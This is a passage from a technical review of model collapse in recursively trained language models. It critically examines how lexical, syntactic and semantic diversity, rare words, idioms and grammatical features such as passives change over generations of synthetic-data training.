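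The other two meanings of "first" cannot show which of these properties disappeared first. Every score in the table is already lower at generation 1, and the study gives no error ranges to show whether the smaller drops are more than chance. No score comes near zero.

### How much of the first drop comes from decoding

Yanzhu Guo and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and nucleus sampling to 0.9 for stories, 0.5 and 0.5 for abstracts, and 0.3 and 0.1 for news. A nucleus setting of 0.1 leaves only the most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%, so the news summaries were decoded almost greedily. Human writers have no such restriction, so it must account for part of the gap at generation 1.

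Other experiments suggest that cautious decoding affects words more than syntax. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, varied the temperature for six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters writing stories. Higher temperatures increased lexical diversity. Syntactic diversity mostly fluctuated, even falling for some models, and semantic diversity showed no consistent trend. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 1 in English and Czech. Lexical diversity was at least as high at temperature 1 in every case except DeepSeek's model in Czech. Cautious decoding therefore probably exaggerates how much more lexical diversity falls than syntactic diversity in the first step. The size of this effect is unknown because the recursive study used only one setting per task. Decoding also affects the later falls in that study, since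 every generation removes improbable words again.

Larger models may not even show the same order in the first step, from human text to model text. In the benchmark by Guo, Shang and Clavel, which involved no recursive training, the models' stories scored 4–11% below human stories in lexical diversity and 11–20% below in syntactic diversity. The comparison is loose because these models had general instruction tuning rather than training on the human stories, and the lexical score averages over sequences of one, two and three words.

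### The order changes with the task

In the news summaries, syntactic diversity falls by 48%, from 3.17 for human text to 1.65 at generation 1, while the type-token ratio falls by only 19%. Syntactic diversity therefore disappears first when measured against human text, the opposite of the result for stories.

Syntactic diversity then rises to 1.95 by generation 3, falls to 1.62 by generation 5, and halves again to 0.82 at generation 6. Between generations 1 and 5, syntactic diversity falls 2% and the type-token ratio falls 35%, so an experiment that stopped there would have found the larger loss in the type-token ratio. By generation 6, the order has reversed, with syntactic diversity down 50% and the type-token ratio down 39%. Fitted rates don't show this reversal, because both properties lose about 10% per generation on average.

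For scientific abstracts, syntactic diversity drops from 4.52 to 3.80 at generation 1, rises to 4.94 by generation 3 and then declines to 4.10. It ends 8% higher than in the first model's output, while the type-token ratio ends 18% lower and distinct-3 39% lower. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues suggest that human abstracts may have less varied syntax than OPT's general pretraining text, which could explain the early rise. They attribute the later decline partly to forgetting and partly to the lack of anything new in the synthetic text.

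Errors may also have contributed to the rise. In the researchers' sample abstract, generation 3 adds a series of sentences about source code, leaderboards and data licences, with several web links. The models had learned to end abstracts with links and repeated the pattern unnaturally. Such additions could make sentence structures more varied without making the writing richer, but the researchers did not test this.

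### Does content really survive better than form?

Yanzhu Guo and colleagues conclude that synthetic training data affects diversity of form more than diversity of content. From human text to generation 6, semantic diversity fell by 3% for stories and 8% for abstracts, and ended at its original level for news. The type-token ratio fell by between 45% and 73%. The evidence is less uniform for syntax, where diversity fell by 60% for stories and 74% for news but only 9% for abstracts, close to the 8% fall in their semantic diversity.

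These percentages come from scales that are not comparable. Suppose a model's sentences are spread evenly over 50 topics, with an average distance of 30 between sentences on the same topic and 45 between sentences on different topics. The semantic score is then 45 − 15/50 = 44.7. If 45 of the topics disappear, it falls to 45 − 15/5 = 42.0. Losing nine tenths of the topics lowers the score by only 6%, whereas losing nine tenths of the different words in a text of fixed length lowers the type-token ratio by 90%. A small fall in semantic diversity can therefore reflect a large loss of content.

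Direct tests of the measure support this concern. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 measures correctly ranked sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The sets differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. Average pairwise distance, the type of measure behind the stable semantic scores, did worse than several alternatives, and the researchers advise against using it. Its performance varied with the embedding model, and they did not test the one that Yanzhu Guo and colleagues used.

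The score also moves little in other studies. Guo, Shang and Clavel found it stable across models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while lexical diversity rose with model size. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), which adapted the same measure, found a difference of only 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 and suggests that general questions lead different models to similar content. But Kovač and colleagues used a version of the measure with a different embedding model and did find losses, especially on one of their Reddit datasets.

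The prompts may also help explain the stability. Every summary, abstract and story in the recursive study began from human-written material, which kept supplying varied subjects however narrow the model's own range became. A series of models sampled without prompts would be a harder test of whether content survives.

Measures of syntactic diversity also differ in scale. Human stories from the same Reddit collection score 4.84 in the recursive study and 65.35 on the measure of the same name in the later benchmark. A 54% fall on the first scale is not necessarily a 54% fall on the second, so how much more syntactic diversity falls than lexical diversity after generation 1 depends partly on how the researchers built the measure.

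The study also tests only one small model, and only in English, although Yanzhu Guo and colleagues expect the decline to recur in other models. Six generations of stories alone took about 700 hours of processor time, which limited how many models they could test.

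## Rare words and idioms

A falling type-token ratio shows that later generations use fewer different words, but not which words are missing. Probability theory predicts that the rarest words disappear first, and roughly how many remain after a given number of generations. Le compared trained models with this prediction. Some lost rare words at the predicted rate, one lost them faster and one more slowly. There are reasons to expect idioms to be easily lost too, but nobody appears to have counted them over generations of recursive training.

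### Why even a perfect model loses words

Imagine a model that has learned the word frequencies of its training corpus perfectly. If "heron" makes up a share p of the corpus, the model writes "heron" with probability p. It now writes a new corpus of n words by pure sampling. Each new word is something other than "heron" with probability 1 − p, so the chance that "heron" never comes up is

P(missing) = (1 − p)ⁿ

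*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* calculates the chance that a word occurring once in a corpus of 100,000 words is missing from the next 100,000. The word's probability p is 0.00001, so the chance is 0.99999 to the power of 100,000, or 37%. The length of the corpus hardly matters if both corpora are the same length. A word that occurs once in ten billion words also has a 37% chance of being missing from the next ten billion.

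A word missing from the new corpus is permanently lost to later models unless fresh human text, earlier data that the researchers kept, or pretrained weights reintroduce it.

In this process, the expected frequency of any word, common or rare, stays the same from one generation to the next, and only chance moves it up or down. This is *neutral drift*, and for single words it is mathematically identical to the Wright–Fisher model in population genetics, which describes how gene variants become more or less common by chance in a population of limited size. A word that occurs c times typically gains or loses about √c occurrences per generation. For a word with 10,000 occurrences, that is a change of about 1%. A word that occurs only once may well disappear in the next generation, and it cannot return after that.

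Drift removes rare errors in the same way. In a small test on Jane Austen's novels, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* added rare spelling variants to the text before the first generation. After generation 1, the number of variants still in use fell and the standard spellings became more common, but some rare correct words also disappeared.

### How quickly words disappear

If words with a single occurrence lost 37% of their number in every generation, only 1% of them would be left after ten. The real loss is slower, because some of the survivors occur two or three times in the next corpus and are then safer. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how much slower. Their result is easiest to understand by following the copies of a single occurrence. On average it leaves one copy in the next corpus, but it may leave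 none or several, and each copy then leaves copies of its own. Let d(k) be the chance that no copies remain after k generations. Then

d(1) = e⁻¹ = 0.37

d(k + 1) = e^(−(1 − d(k)))

This gives 0.53 after two generations and 0.84 after ten. A word that starts with c occurrences disappears only if the copies of every occurrence die out, so the chance that it is missing after k generations is d(k)^c. For a word with ten occurrences, the chance after ten generations is 0.842^10, or 18%. The table applies the same formula to other starting counts.

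| Occurrences at the start | Missing after 1 generation | Missing after 5 | Missing after 10 | Generation at which the chance passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 2 |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% | 8 |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% | 27 |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | about 286 |

The time it takes to lose a word grows almost in proportion to its starting count. Suresh and colleagues conclude that models that closely reproduce their training frequencies may take very many generations to forget relatively frequent words and phrases. They checked their formula on the Wikipedia corpus WikiText-2, using simple models that choose each word based on the few words before it and write a million tokens per generation. The formula assumes that each word is drawn independently, but it still gave close bounds on the surviving vocabulary for these models.

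A particular word disappears slowly if it occurs often enough, but rare words as a group disappear quickly. A larger corpus contains more occurrences of "heron", which makes that word less likely to disappear, but it also contains new words that occur only once. In the human medical abstracts that Lai and colleagues studied, 52% of the distinct words occurred only once. At that proportion, sampling alone would remove about a fifth of the vocabulary in the first generation.

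Words may also disappear from real texts faster than the formula predicts, because they occur in clusters. If all ten occurrences of "heron" come from one article, the word survives only if the next model generates at least one such article. If the model generates them as often as they appeared in the corpus, the chance that "heron" disappears in one generation is closer to 37% than to zero.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* examines how the process ends for the words that can follow one fixed context, such as "She looked out of the". If each generation trains only on the previous model's text, one word eventually has all the probability. Each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. With the probabilities used earlier in this report, "window" would be the only word left in 60% of series of models, "door" in 32% and "porthole" in 8%.

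If the starting distribution is varied, the expected time until only one word is left in a context is between roughly n and n² generations, where n is the number of times the context occurs in each corpus. Simulations with n between 10 and 400 suggest that it is close to n. The loss can be quick even in a large corpus, because most contexts of several words are rare and so have a small n. The paper measures variety as the chance that two random draws from the same context give different words, and this chance shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation. Ten generations therefore remove 40% of the variety in a context that occurs 20 times, but only 0.001% in one that occurs a million times. So "porthole" can disappear after "She looked out of the" long before it disappears from descriptions of ships.

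Keeping older text in the training data delays collapse. In simulations with only ten samples per generation, training on the output of the last few models postponed total collapse but did not prevent it. When each sample was drawn at random from all earlier stages, including the original data, only one of 100 runs collapsed within 500 generations.

### Trained models compared with neutral drift

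These calculations assume a model that copies frequencies perfectly. To find out how real models differ, Le ran series with no human text after the start and compared their rare-word coverage with what drift alone would leave. Rare words here are all those outside the 1,000 most frequent.

The simplest models were word trigrams, which choose each word mainly based on the two words before it. One series started from 30,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and another from the same amount of Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Every later generation trained on an equally long sample from the previous model. Le ran each series five times for 12 generations. For the drift prediction, Le drew each generation's 30,000 tokens independently from the word frequencies of the previous corpus. The prediction has no parameter that could be adjusted to fit the results.

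| Model | Starting text | Generations | Rare-word coverage (start = 1) | Predicted by drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word trigram | Darwin | 12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Word trigram | Melville | 12 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Character transformer | Darwin | 6 | 0.04 | not reported |
| OPT-125m, restart | Wikipedia | 10 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

For the trigram models, the prediction was off by at most 0.028 in any generation. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs once has a 14% chance of lasting 12 generations, and a word that occurs twice has a 25% chance. The coverage of about 0.20 would therefore be expected if most of the rare words started with one or two occurrences.

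The trigram models became much worse in other ways. Perplexity on human text grew 7.7-fold for Darwin and 4.1-fold for Melville, and a sample from generation 12 reads "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." But this decline did not speed up the loss of words. Trigram models generate whole words, so they cannot misspell them, and they evidently also kept the words in about the right proportions.

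The character transformer, a small neural network that writes letter by letter, shows what happens when a model copies words less accurately. In three runs, Le trained it from random weights in each generation on 60,000 characters of Darwin. After six generations, coverage had fallen to 0.04. Drift alone would leave about 0.23 even if every rare word had started with a single occurrence. Le explains that most of the loss came in the first generation, when the model misspelled most rare words.

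### How pretrained weights protect rare words

In a restart experiment, OPT-125m lost fewer rare words over 10 generations than drift predicts. Each generation trained on 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens, taken first from Wikipedia and then from the previous model's output. Rare-word coverage was 0.75 after the first round, slightly below the predicted 0.78. By generation 10 it was 0.59, far above the predicted 0.33.

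The rare words must have come from something other than the training text. Le attributes them to the pretrained weights, since each generation started again from those weights. A model could therefore write "heron" even if the word was missing from its fine-tuning text.

The shape of the decline fits this explanation. Le fitted a curve that splits the rare words into two groups, with 28% disappearing at a rate of 82% per generation and the other 72% at 2%. The first group may consist of words that the pretrained model seldom writes unless it has just seen them, but this is a guess because the fit doesn't identify the words in each group.

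Le took the list of rare words from the whole collection of human text, not just from the sample that trained generation 0. The coverage figure of 0.59 therefore also includes listed words that were absent from that sample and that OPT wrote because of its pretraining. It does not mean that 59% of the original rare words survived through every generation.

Le tested the explanation further by comparing restart with inherit. The text was 20,700 abstracts of computational linguistics papers, written between January 2023 and October 2026, after OPT's pretraining. In both designs, 30% of every training corpus was fresh human text. The restarted models had an excess prediction error of 0.48 nats for rare words and 0.21 for frequent ones. With inherit, the excess for rare words was 0.83 nats, so these models gave rare words about 44% of the probability that models trained on fresh human text alone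 did.

The inheriting models' error on rare words was also still growing by 0.07 nats per generation in all four runs, while the restarted models' error had almost stopped growing, at 0.007. This supports Le's explanation, because each round of training in the inherit design alters the weights and nothing restores them. (Inheriting had the opposite effect on Le's invented facts, which models remembered better as long as the facts stayed the same.) New vocabulary contributed little to the result. When Le replaced all the abstracts with later ones in every generation, the error on rare words rose by 0.04 nats with restart and fell by 0.09 with inherit.

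The OPT-125m result on Wikipedia therefore applies to developers who can return to weights trained on human text. A developer who pretrains a new model from random weights, on text that has already lost its rare words, has no such weights to return to. The trigram models and the character transformer are closer to this case, but they are far simpler than the models developers use.

Evidence from larger models is less specific. Dongxin Guo and colleagues also restarted every generation from pretrained weights, using 7-billion-parameter models, but none of their four main measures tracks which rare words survive. They also used cautious decoding, which removes improbable words beyond those lost by chance. Le's runs used pure sampling, so they come closer to showing the effect of chance alone.

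### Why idioms might be more fragile than words

*From Solving a Problem Boldly to Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2021) defines an idiom as a phrase whose meaning a reader cannot always work out from its words. For example, "spill the beans" has nothing to do with beans. Because idioms often consist of ordinary words, a corpus can lose "spill the beans" but keep "spill", "the" and "beans". Neither the type-token ratio nor rare-word coverage would detect the loss.

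Idioms are vulnerable partly because individual phrases are much rarer than individual words. In Massaro's human corpus of eight million words, each distinct word occurs 65 times on average, each three-word sequence 1.5 times and each four-word sequence 1.1 times. Most phrases can therefore disappear by chance within a few generations.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* measured this loss directly, though not for idioms. It trained trigram models on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, the novels of Jane Austen and the works of Charles Darwin. After 12 generations with full replacement, between 41% and 47% of the different words were left, but only 17% to 21% of the different three-word sequences. (When each generation replaced only a quarter of the corpus, the figures were 83% to 86% for words and 66% to 72% for sequences.)

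The paper attributes the difference to the greater number of ways a sequence can be lost, since all three words have to survive and the model has to produce them in the same order. But rarity alone could explain most of the difference. Under neutral drift, 14% of items that start with a single occurrence last 12 generations, and most three-word sequences occur only once or twice. Most of these sequences are also chance combinations rather than idioms.

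The effect of losing a phrase depends on how much of it remains in the corpus. If "spill the" still occurs but "beans" no longer follows it, a simple trigram model can never again write "beans" after those two words. If "spill the" is also missing, the model *backs off*, choosing the next word using only the shorter context "the". The text continues smoothly but becomes more generic. Neural models do not store separate counts for each context and can produce sequences that were not in their training text, so they may not lose the phrase permanently.

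The length of an idiom might matter as well as its rarity. For illustration, if a model reproduces each word of a four-word idiom correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole idiom survives one generation in 0.95⁴ = 81% of cases and five generations in 0.95²⁰ = 36%. A single word with the same probability would survive five generations in 77% of cases. The value of 0.95 is invented, and the calculation ignores new uses of the idiom that the model might add elsewhere.

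The illustration's weak point is that it treats the words in an idiom as independent. After "spill the", "beans" is one of only a few likely words, so a model that has begun the idiom will probably finish it. If only the first word were uncertain, the idiom would survive five generations as often as the single word does. *From Solving a Problem Boldly to Cutting the Gordian Knot* draws on a theory that people store idioms as whole units in a mental dictionary. If language models do something similar, an idiom should disappear at the same rate as an equally rare word, but if they assemble idioms word by word, longer ones should disappear faster. Existing experiments on recursive training do not settle which is the case.

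### Stock phrases that become more common

Some fixed phrases are more common in model-written text than in human text. The phrase "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the English model-written corpus of *AI Brown and AI Koditex* and never in the human corpus used for comparison. The shorter "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in the model text and seven times in the human text. Instruction-tuned models from several companies use the phrase.

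In Massaro's comparison, model text also contained 21% fewer distinct four-word sequences than human text of about the same length. So models can use a narrower range of phrases overall while repeating a few far more often. Models from different companies share this preference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A common idiom may therefore spread while rarer ones disappear. But both comparisons involve a single round of generation, so neither shows what would happen to these phrases over a series of models.

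Phrase counts can also mislead when a model starts repeating itself. One of the most frequent four-word sequences in the Czech model text was "proti proti proti proti" ("against against against against"), which came from a single text by a version of Google's Gemini.

### What an experiment on idioms would need

No published experiment appears to have tracked idioms or other figurative language through recursive training. *A linguistic analysis* (2024) stated that no thorough linguistic analysis of model collapse existed yet. Dongxin Guo and colleagues have since tracked 50 grammatical constructions over ten generations. Their list includes some partly fixed expressions, such as phrasal verbs ("give up"), light verbs ("take a walk") and the comparative correlative ("the more, the better"), but does not mention idioms.

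A useful experiment would compare idioms with literal phrases of the same length and frequency. If both disappeared at the same rate, rarity would be enough to explain the loss. If idioms disappeared faster, that would suggest that their figurative meaning or the contexts in which people use them also matter. Researchers would have to count literal uses separately, such as "spill the beans" in a sentence about actual beans.

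The samples would have to be large. Dongxin Guo and colleagues began with 50,000 human passages of 100 to 300 tokens each, or 5 to 15 million tokens in total. An idiom that people use once per million tokens would occur five to 15 times in such a corpus. Neutral drift alone would have a 42% chance of removing the idiom within ten generations if it started with five occurrences, and an 8% chance if it started with 15. Researchers would therefore need to follow many idioms, because any one of them could easily disappear by chance.

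## Sentence structure: questions, passives and embedded clauses

Sampling error can remove a rare idiom within a few generations, but it hardly affects a construction as common as the passive. GPT-2 writes passives such as "the window was painted" about 5.6 times per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, each of Ming Liu's 768,000-token synthetic corpora would contain roughly 4,300 passives. Sampling error would typically change that number by about 65, or 1.5%, per generation, so it cannot explain why passives became 51% rarer over two generations in Ming Liu's series of GPT-2 models.

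In Ming Liu's explanation, a feature declines faster the more nested grammatical relations it needs, and its initial rarity matters less.

### Four levels of structural depth

*Structural depth* is a score from 0 to 3 for the number of nested grammatical relations that a feature requires. Ming Liu gave a score to each of 17 features before analysing their decline:

- **Level 0** features can be added to a sentence without changing its grammar. They are discourse markers ("however", "moreover"), hedges ("perhaps", "some argue"), em-dashes and exclamation marks.
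- **Level 1** features need one relation, as when "and" joins two verbs in "Ann sang and danced". The others are the regular past tense ("walked"), sentences that open with "and", "but" or "so", quotation marks, colons and semicolons.
- **Level 2** features need a relation inside another. They include passives, relative clauses ("the letter that Ann wrote"), adverbial clauses ("because it rained"), questions, parentheses and the irregular past tense ("wrote").
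- **Level 3** contains only the subjunctive, as in "Bob insisted that Ann leave", where the main verb requires a clause and the clause requires a special verb form.

The proposed mechanism is that a complex sentence requires a series of choices, and a model can choose a simpler structure at each one. To write "the letter that Ann wrote arrived", a model has to open a clause after "letter", give that clause its own subject and verb, and then return to the main sentence. If it simplifies slightly too often, the next model trains on text with fewer such clauses and produces fewer still. As an invented example, suppose each level of depth removes 5% of a feature's occurrences per generation. After ten generations, 60% of a level-1 feature would remain, 36% of a level-2 feature and 21% of a level-3 feature.

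On this account level-0 features should stay level, but several of them grew. Ming Liu therefore adds a second term, with α and β as positive constants:

change per generation ∝ −α × depth + β × sampling dependence

Sampling dependence is 1 minus the ratio of a feature's rate under greedy decoding to its rate under nucleus sampling, with a minimum of zero. GPT-2 wrote 1.60 discourse markers per 1,000 tokens with nucleus sampling and only 0.08 with greedy decoding, so the markers' sampling dependence is 0.95. Ming Liu argues that sampled text contains too many of these markers, and that the next model learns the excess and writes even more. This could explain why an excess grows but not how it begins, because pure sampling reproduces a model's own frequencies on average.

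The same measurements are hard to reconcile with the depth term. GPT-2 wrote 13.24 passives per 1,000 tokens with greedy decoding, more than twice as many as with sampling, although greedy text often repeats itself and a few repeated sentences may have inflated the count. If every step in forming a passive were likely to fail, greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, should not produce so many. Ming Liu argues that depth outweighs the passive's advantage under greedy decoding over the generations. With the greedy-to-nucleus ratio held constant, depth still has a correlation of 0.49 with decline, just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057).

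### What happened in GPT-2

Ming Liu ran the same loop to generation 10 on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and three Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights. In each generation, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens from 32 prompts, and the next generation's model trained on them for one pass under the inherit design. Liu then counted the features per token in 2,000 of the texts.

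For GPT-2, the changes since generation 0 were:

| Feature | Level | Generation 2 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers | 0 | +45% | +115% | +126% |
| Hedges | 0 | +27% | +59% | +44% |
| Em-dashes | 0 | +10% | +30% | +29% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −83% | −97% | −99% |
| Regular past tense | 1 | +28% | +53% | +80% |
| Sentence-opening "and", "but", "so" | 1 | −18% | −2% | +19% |
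| Coordination within sentences | 1 | −9% | −18% | −14% |
| Quotation marks | 1 | −17% | −11% | −15% |
| Colons | 1 | −49% | −63% | −65% |
| Semicolons | 1 | −63% | −72% | −64% |
| Question marks | 2 | −79% | −95% | −92% |
| Parentheses | 2 | −54% | −64% | −57% |
| Passives | 2 | −51% | −67% | −56% |
| Irregular past tense | 2 | −31% | −46% | −52% |
| Relative clauses | 2 | −26% | −34% | −28% |
| Adverbial clauses | 2 | +3% | +8% | +2% |
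| Subjunctives | 3 | −62% | −66% | −53% |

The average changes by level follow the predicted order, at +25%, −10%, −47% and −53%, but the levels overlap a great deal. Colons and semicolons, at level 1, declined more than passives did, and adverbial clauses did not decline at all. By generation 2, deeper features had already generally fallen more, but the four largest losses (exclamation marks, question marks, semicolons and subjunctives) came from four different levels.

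The timing does not fit steady compounding either. At the pace of the first two generations, only about 3% of the passives would have been left by generation 10. They reached their lowest point in the table at generation 4 and then became about a third more frequent. Subjunctives followed the same course. Both recovered in part without any fresh human text, although Ming Liu writes that deep features do not recover once a generation produces too few of them. A drop that levels off at a lower rate would fit the figures better than a decline that continues at the same pace.

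Exclamation marks are the clearest exception because they almost vanished despite needing no grammar. Ming Liu attributes this to their low starting rate of 1.03 per 1,000 tokens, which left them too rare to enter the cycle of growth. But hedges started at 1.16 per 1,000 tokens and grew by 44%. This explanation works only if the threshold for growth lies between 1.03 and 1.16, which the theory does not predict.

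### Depth compared with rarity

To compare the two explanations, Ming Liu calculated the rank correlations of depth and of frequency at generation 0 with the rate of decline. A correlation of 1 for depth would mean that deeper features always declined faster, and 0 would mean that depth made no difference. Pooling 17 features from each of five models gives correlations of 0.54 for depth and 0.225 for frequency. Averaging each feature over the five models first gives 0.66 for depth and 0.08 for frequency. Depth accounts for only about 29% of the variation in rank in the pooled data.

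A positive correlation with frequency means that more common features declined slightly faster, the opposite of what we would expect if rarer features declined faster. In GPT-2 alone, the correlation is −0.19, which does fit that expectation, although Ming Liu describes it as the wrong sign. A direct test of whether depth predicts decline better than frequency gave p = 0.059, so depth is probably the better predictor, but this isn't firmly established.

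The comparison also does not test what happens to rare words, so it cannot show that passives disappear before they do. Even the subjunctive, at 0.24 per 1,000 tokens, would occur about 180 times in each corpus, so sampling error is unlikely to eliminate it. The comparison does suggest that rarity does not determine the order in which fairly common features disappear. Dongxin Guo and colleagues tracked individual constructions and found that their frequency correlated strongly with survival (0.73). They put the passive in the middle of the order, after constructions that depend on context.

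Ming Liu also ran a control in which GPT-2 trained on 3,000 new human texts from the web in every generation, with the same settings. The correlation with depth was 0.04. No feature declined by more than about 2% per generation, which is good evidence that synthetic text, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the large losses. The control is weaker evidence about depth because, with only 17 features, chance could easily produce the gap between 0.04 and the 0.37 that Ming Liu found for GPT-2 trained on its own output.

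A few pairs of similar features illustrate the claim. Em-dashes grew by 29%, while parentheses, which can enclose the same kind of aside, fell by 57%. Sentence-opening conjunctions grew by 19%, while coordination within sentences fell by 14%. But both features in the second pair are at level 1, so depth cannot explain why they diverged. Ming Liu chose the pairs for their contrast and calls them illustrative.

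### Why the text scored as more complex

While passives and questions were disappearing from GPT-2's output, the usual measures of complexity rose:

| Measure | Generation 0 | Generation 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the dependency tree | 3.82 | 5.55 | +45% |
| Clause embedding | 1.86 | 2.48 | +33% |
| Average word length (letters) | 4.91 | 6.15 | +25% |
| Type-token ratio per 100 words | 89.2% | 98.0% | +10% |

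Ming Liu calls this the "Superficial Complexity Paradox". The depth of a dependency tree is the number of links on the longest path from the main verb down to any word, which is different from how deeply clauses are nested. If a parser links each item in a list to the item before it, "Ann saw cats, dogs, birds and fish" has a path of four links, from "saw" through each animal to "fish". The longest path in "Ann saw the cat that Bob chased" has only three, even though the sentence contains one clause inside another. Long chains of simple parts can therefore increase the depth while nested clauses become rarer.

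Longer sentences also increase tree depth, and Ming Liu reports that GPT-2's sentences grew longer. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) found that tree depth increased with utterance length in synthetic conversations between children and adults. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between sentence length and tree depth in medieval Latin documents from Marseille, the highest of six corpora. Part of the 45% rise may therefore come from longer sentences alone.

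The paradox also depends on the unit of measurement. Ming Liu counts passives and relative clauses per token, whereas tree depth is measured per sentence. If sentences double in length and each contains 50% more embedded clauses, the number of embedded clauses rises per sentence but falls per thousand words.

Ming Liu goes further and says that the underlying clause structure is disappearing and being replaced by chains of phrases. The example is less convincing than the counts. Ming Liu describes a generation 10 sentence about climate change as having no passives, no embedded questions and no subordinate clause except one beginning with "while". But the sentence contains an embedded question ("how quickly humans can adapt") and a passive participle ("problems posed by climate change"), and almost all of it is a subordinate clause introduced by "some argue that".

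That opening is a hedge, so using more hedges can add embedded clauses. The 17 features do not include clauses introduced by "that". GPT-2 may have replaced some kinds of embedding with others, and the 33% rise in the embedding score is consistent with this.

Yanzhu Guo and colleagues measured a fall in syntactic diversity. This is compatible with deeper syntax trees, because a corpus can consist of long sentences that all have the same structure. The vocabulary results do conflict, since the type-token ratio fell in Guo's study and rose in Ming Liu's.

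### A possible side effect of the repetition penalty

The repetition penalty of 1.1 in Ming Liu's loop might explain the rising type-token ratio. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced this penalty to stop models from repeating themselves when they nearly always choose the most probable token. It divides the raw score of every token the model has already written by a constant, and *CTRL* recommends about 1.2. A penalty of 1.1 reduces a raw score of 10 to 9.1, which at temperature 1 cuts the token's odds relative to an unused token by about 60%. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) explains that the probability repeated tokens lose goes to other tokens.

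We can only infer how the penalty affects Ming Liu's results, because the paper reports no run that changes only the penalty. Most of the repeated words in a short English text are words like "the", "of" and "and". Penalizing them leads to a wider range of words, the next model learns from that text, and the penalty then applies again. Šuster (2015), in *An investigation into language complexity of World-of-Warcraft game-external texts*, measured a type-token ratio of 74% in 100-word samples of British web pages. GPT-2 was already at 89% in generation 0 and reached 98% by generation 10, or about two repeated words in every hundred, which is hardly possible in ordinary English prose.

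The penalty could also affect grammar. Full stops are tokens, so penalizing them would make sentences longer and their parse trees deeper. Passives would become rarer because they need forms of "be", which a text usually contains already, while connectives that have not yet appeared would become more likely. This would explain the initial excess of discourse markers, which Ming Liu's theory does not. However, the inference does not fit the increase in em-dashes, which are also repeated tokens.

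The control with human text cannot settle the question. Even if its models also wrote with the penalty, their output never became training text, so any effect could not build up. Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on its own output and found the reverse of Ming Liu's result, with the text becoming more and more repetitive. Differences in decoding are one possible reason. Rerunning Ming Liu's loop with only the penalty switched off would be a cheap test, since all five series together cost less than $400 in computing time.

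### Larger models lose less

In the Pythia models, many of the deep features did not collapse. They grew, but by less than the surface features. The average changes by generation 10 were:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% | 0.37 |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% | 0.61 |
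| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% | 0.50 |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% | 0.71 |

The correlation can be high even when little disappears, because it compares only the order of the features. Pythia-2.8B has the highest correlation of the five models, but its level-2 features fell by only 3% on average and its subjunctives rose slightly. The second-highest correlation belongs to the second-smallest model, which doesn't fit Ming Liu's interpretation that the effect strengthens with model size.

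Pythia-1.4B does not follow the order, since its level-2 features grew more than its level-1 features. Ming Liu traces this to parentheses, which became more than eight times as frequent when the model drifted into text resembling forum posts. Without them, the level-2 average drops to +12% and the correlation rises to 0.68. The explanation is reasonable, but excluding parentheses removes a contrary case after the fact. It also doesn't explain why question marks grew by 44% in this model when they fell by 92% in GPT-2. Passives changed more consistently, falling by 50% in Pythia-1.4B and 56% in GPT-2. Relative clauses also fell, by 11% and 28% respectively.

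The result for GPT-2 alone is not statistically significant, since a correlation at least as strong as 0.37 would occur by chance about 14% of the time (p = 0.14). Ming Liu replies that 17 features are too few to test a single model, which is why the paper relies on the pooled data. After a correction for testing five models, only Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B are individually significant. The three Pythia models also trained on the same original data, so they are not fully independent.

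Repeat runs raise more doubt. Ming Liu ran GPT-2 three more times for six generations and found correlations between 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.42 in the main run after the same number of generations. Liu attributes the difference to random seeds, but one of the reruns used the same seed as the main run. Liu also stresses that all three correlations were positive, but that would happen by chance one time in eight if there were no real effect. Liu advises against using depth to diagnose a single short series, and finds that the pooled correlation climbs from 0.22 at generation 1 to about 0.54 by generation 5, where it levels off.

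All five are small base models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared older and newer chatbot-style models with human news writing and found that the newer models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions, while the range in human news stayed stable. These models were not each trained on the previous one's output, and their instruction training could account for the narrowing. The finding still suggests that progress in language models does not by itself make their grammar more varied.

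### Debatable labels and imperfect counts

The depth scores involve judgment. Ming Liu placed the irregular past at level 2 because irregular verbs in a sample of the texts tended to occur at the ends of clauses and in embedded clauses, even though "wrote" requires no more nesting than "walked". Ming Liu found that the pooled correlation remains highly significant when the irregular past is moved to level 1.

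Parentheses are harder to score. They have a depth score of 2 because they hold material set apart from the sentence, but em-dashes do the same in "the dog — an old one — slept" and have a score of 0. Ranking the GPT-2 features by their change at generation 10 gives a correlation with depth of 0.38, and changing the score for parentheses to 0 lowers it to 0.26. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change would strengthen the correlation because parentheses became more common there. Ming Liu suggests separating parentheses from clauses in future work.

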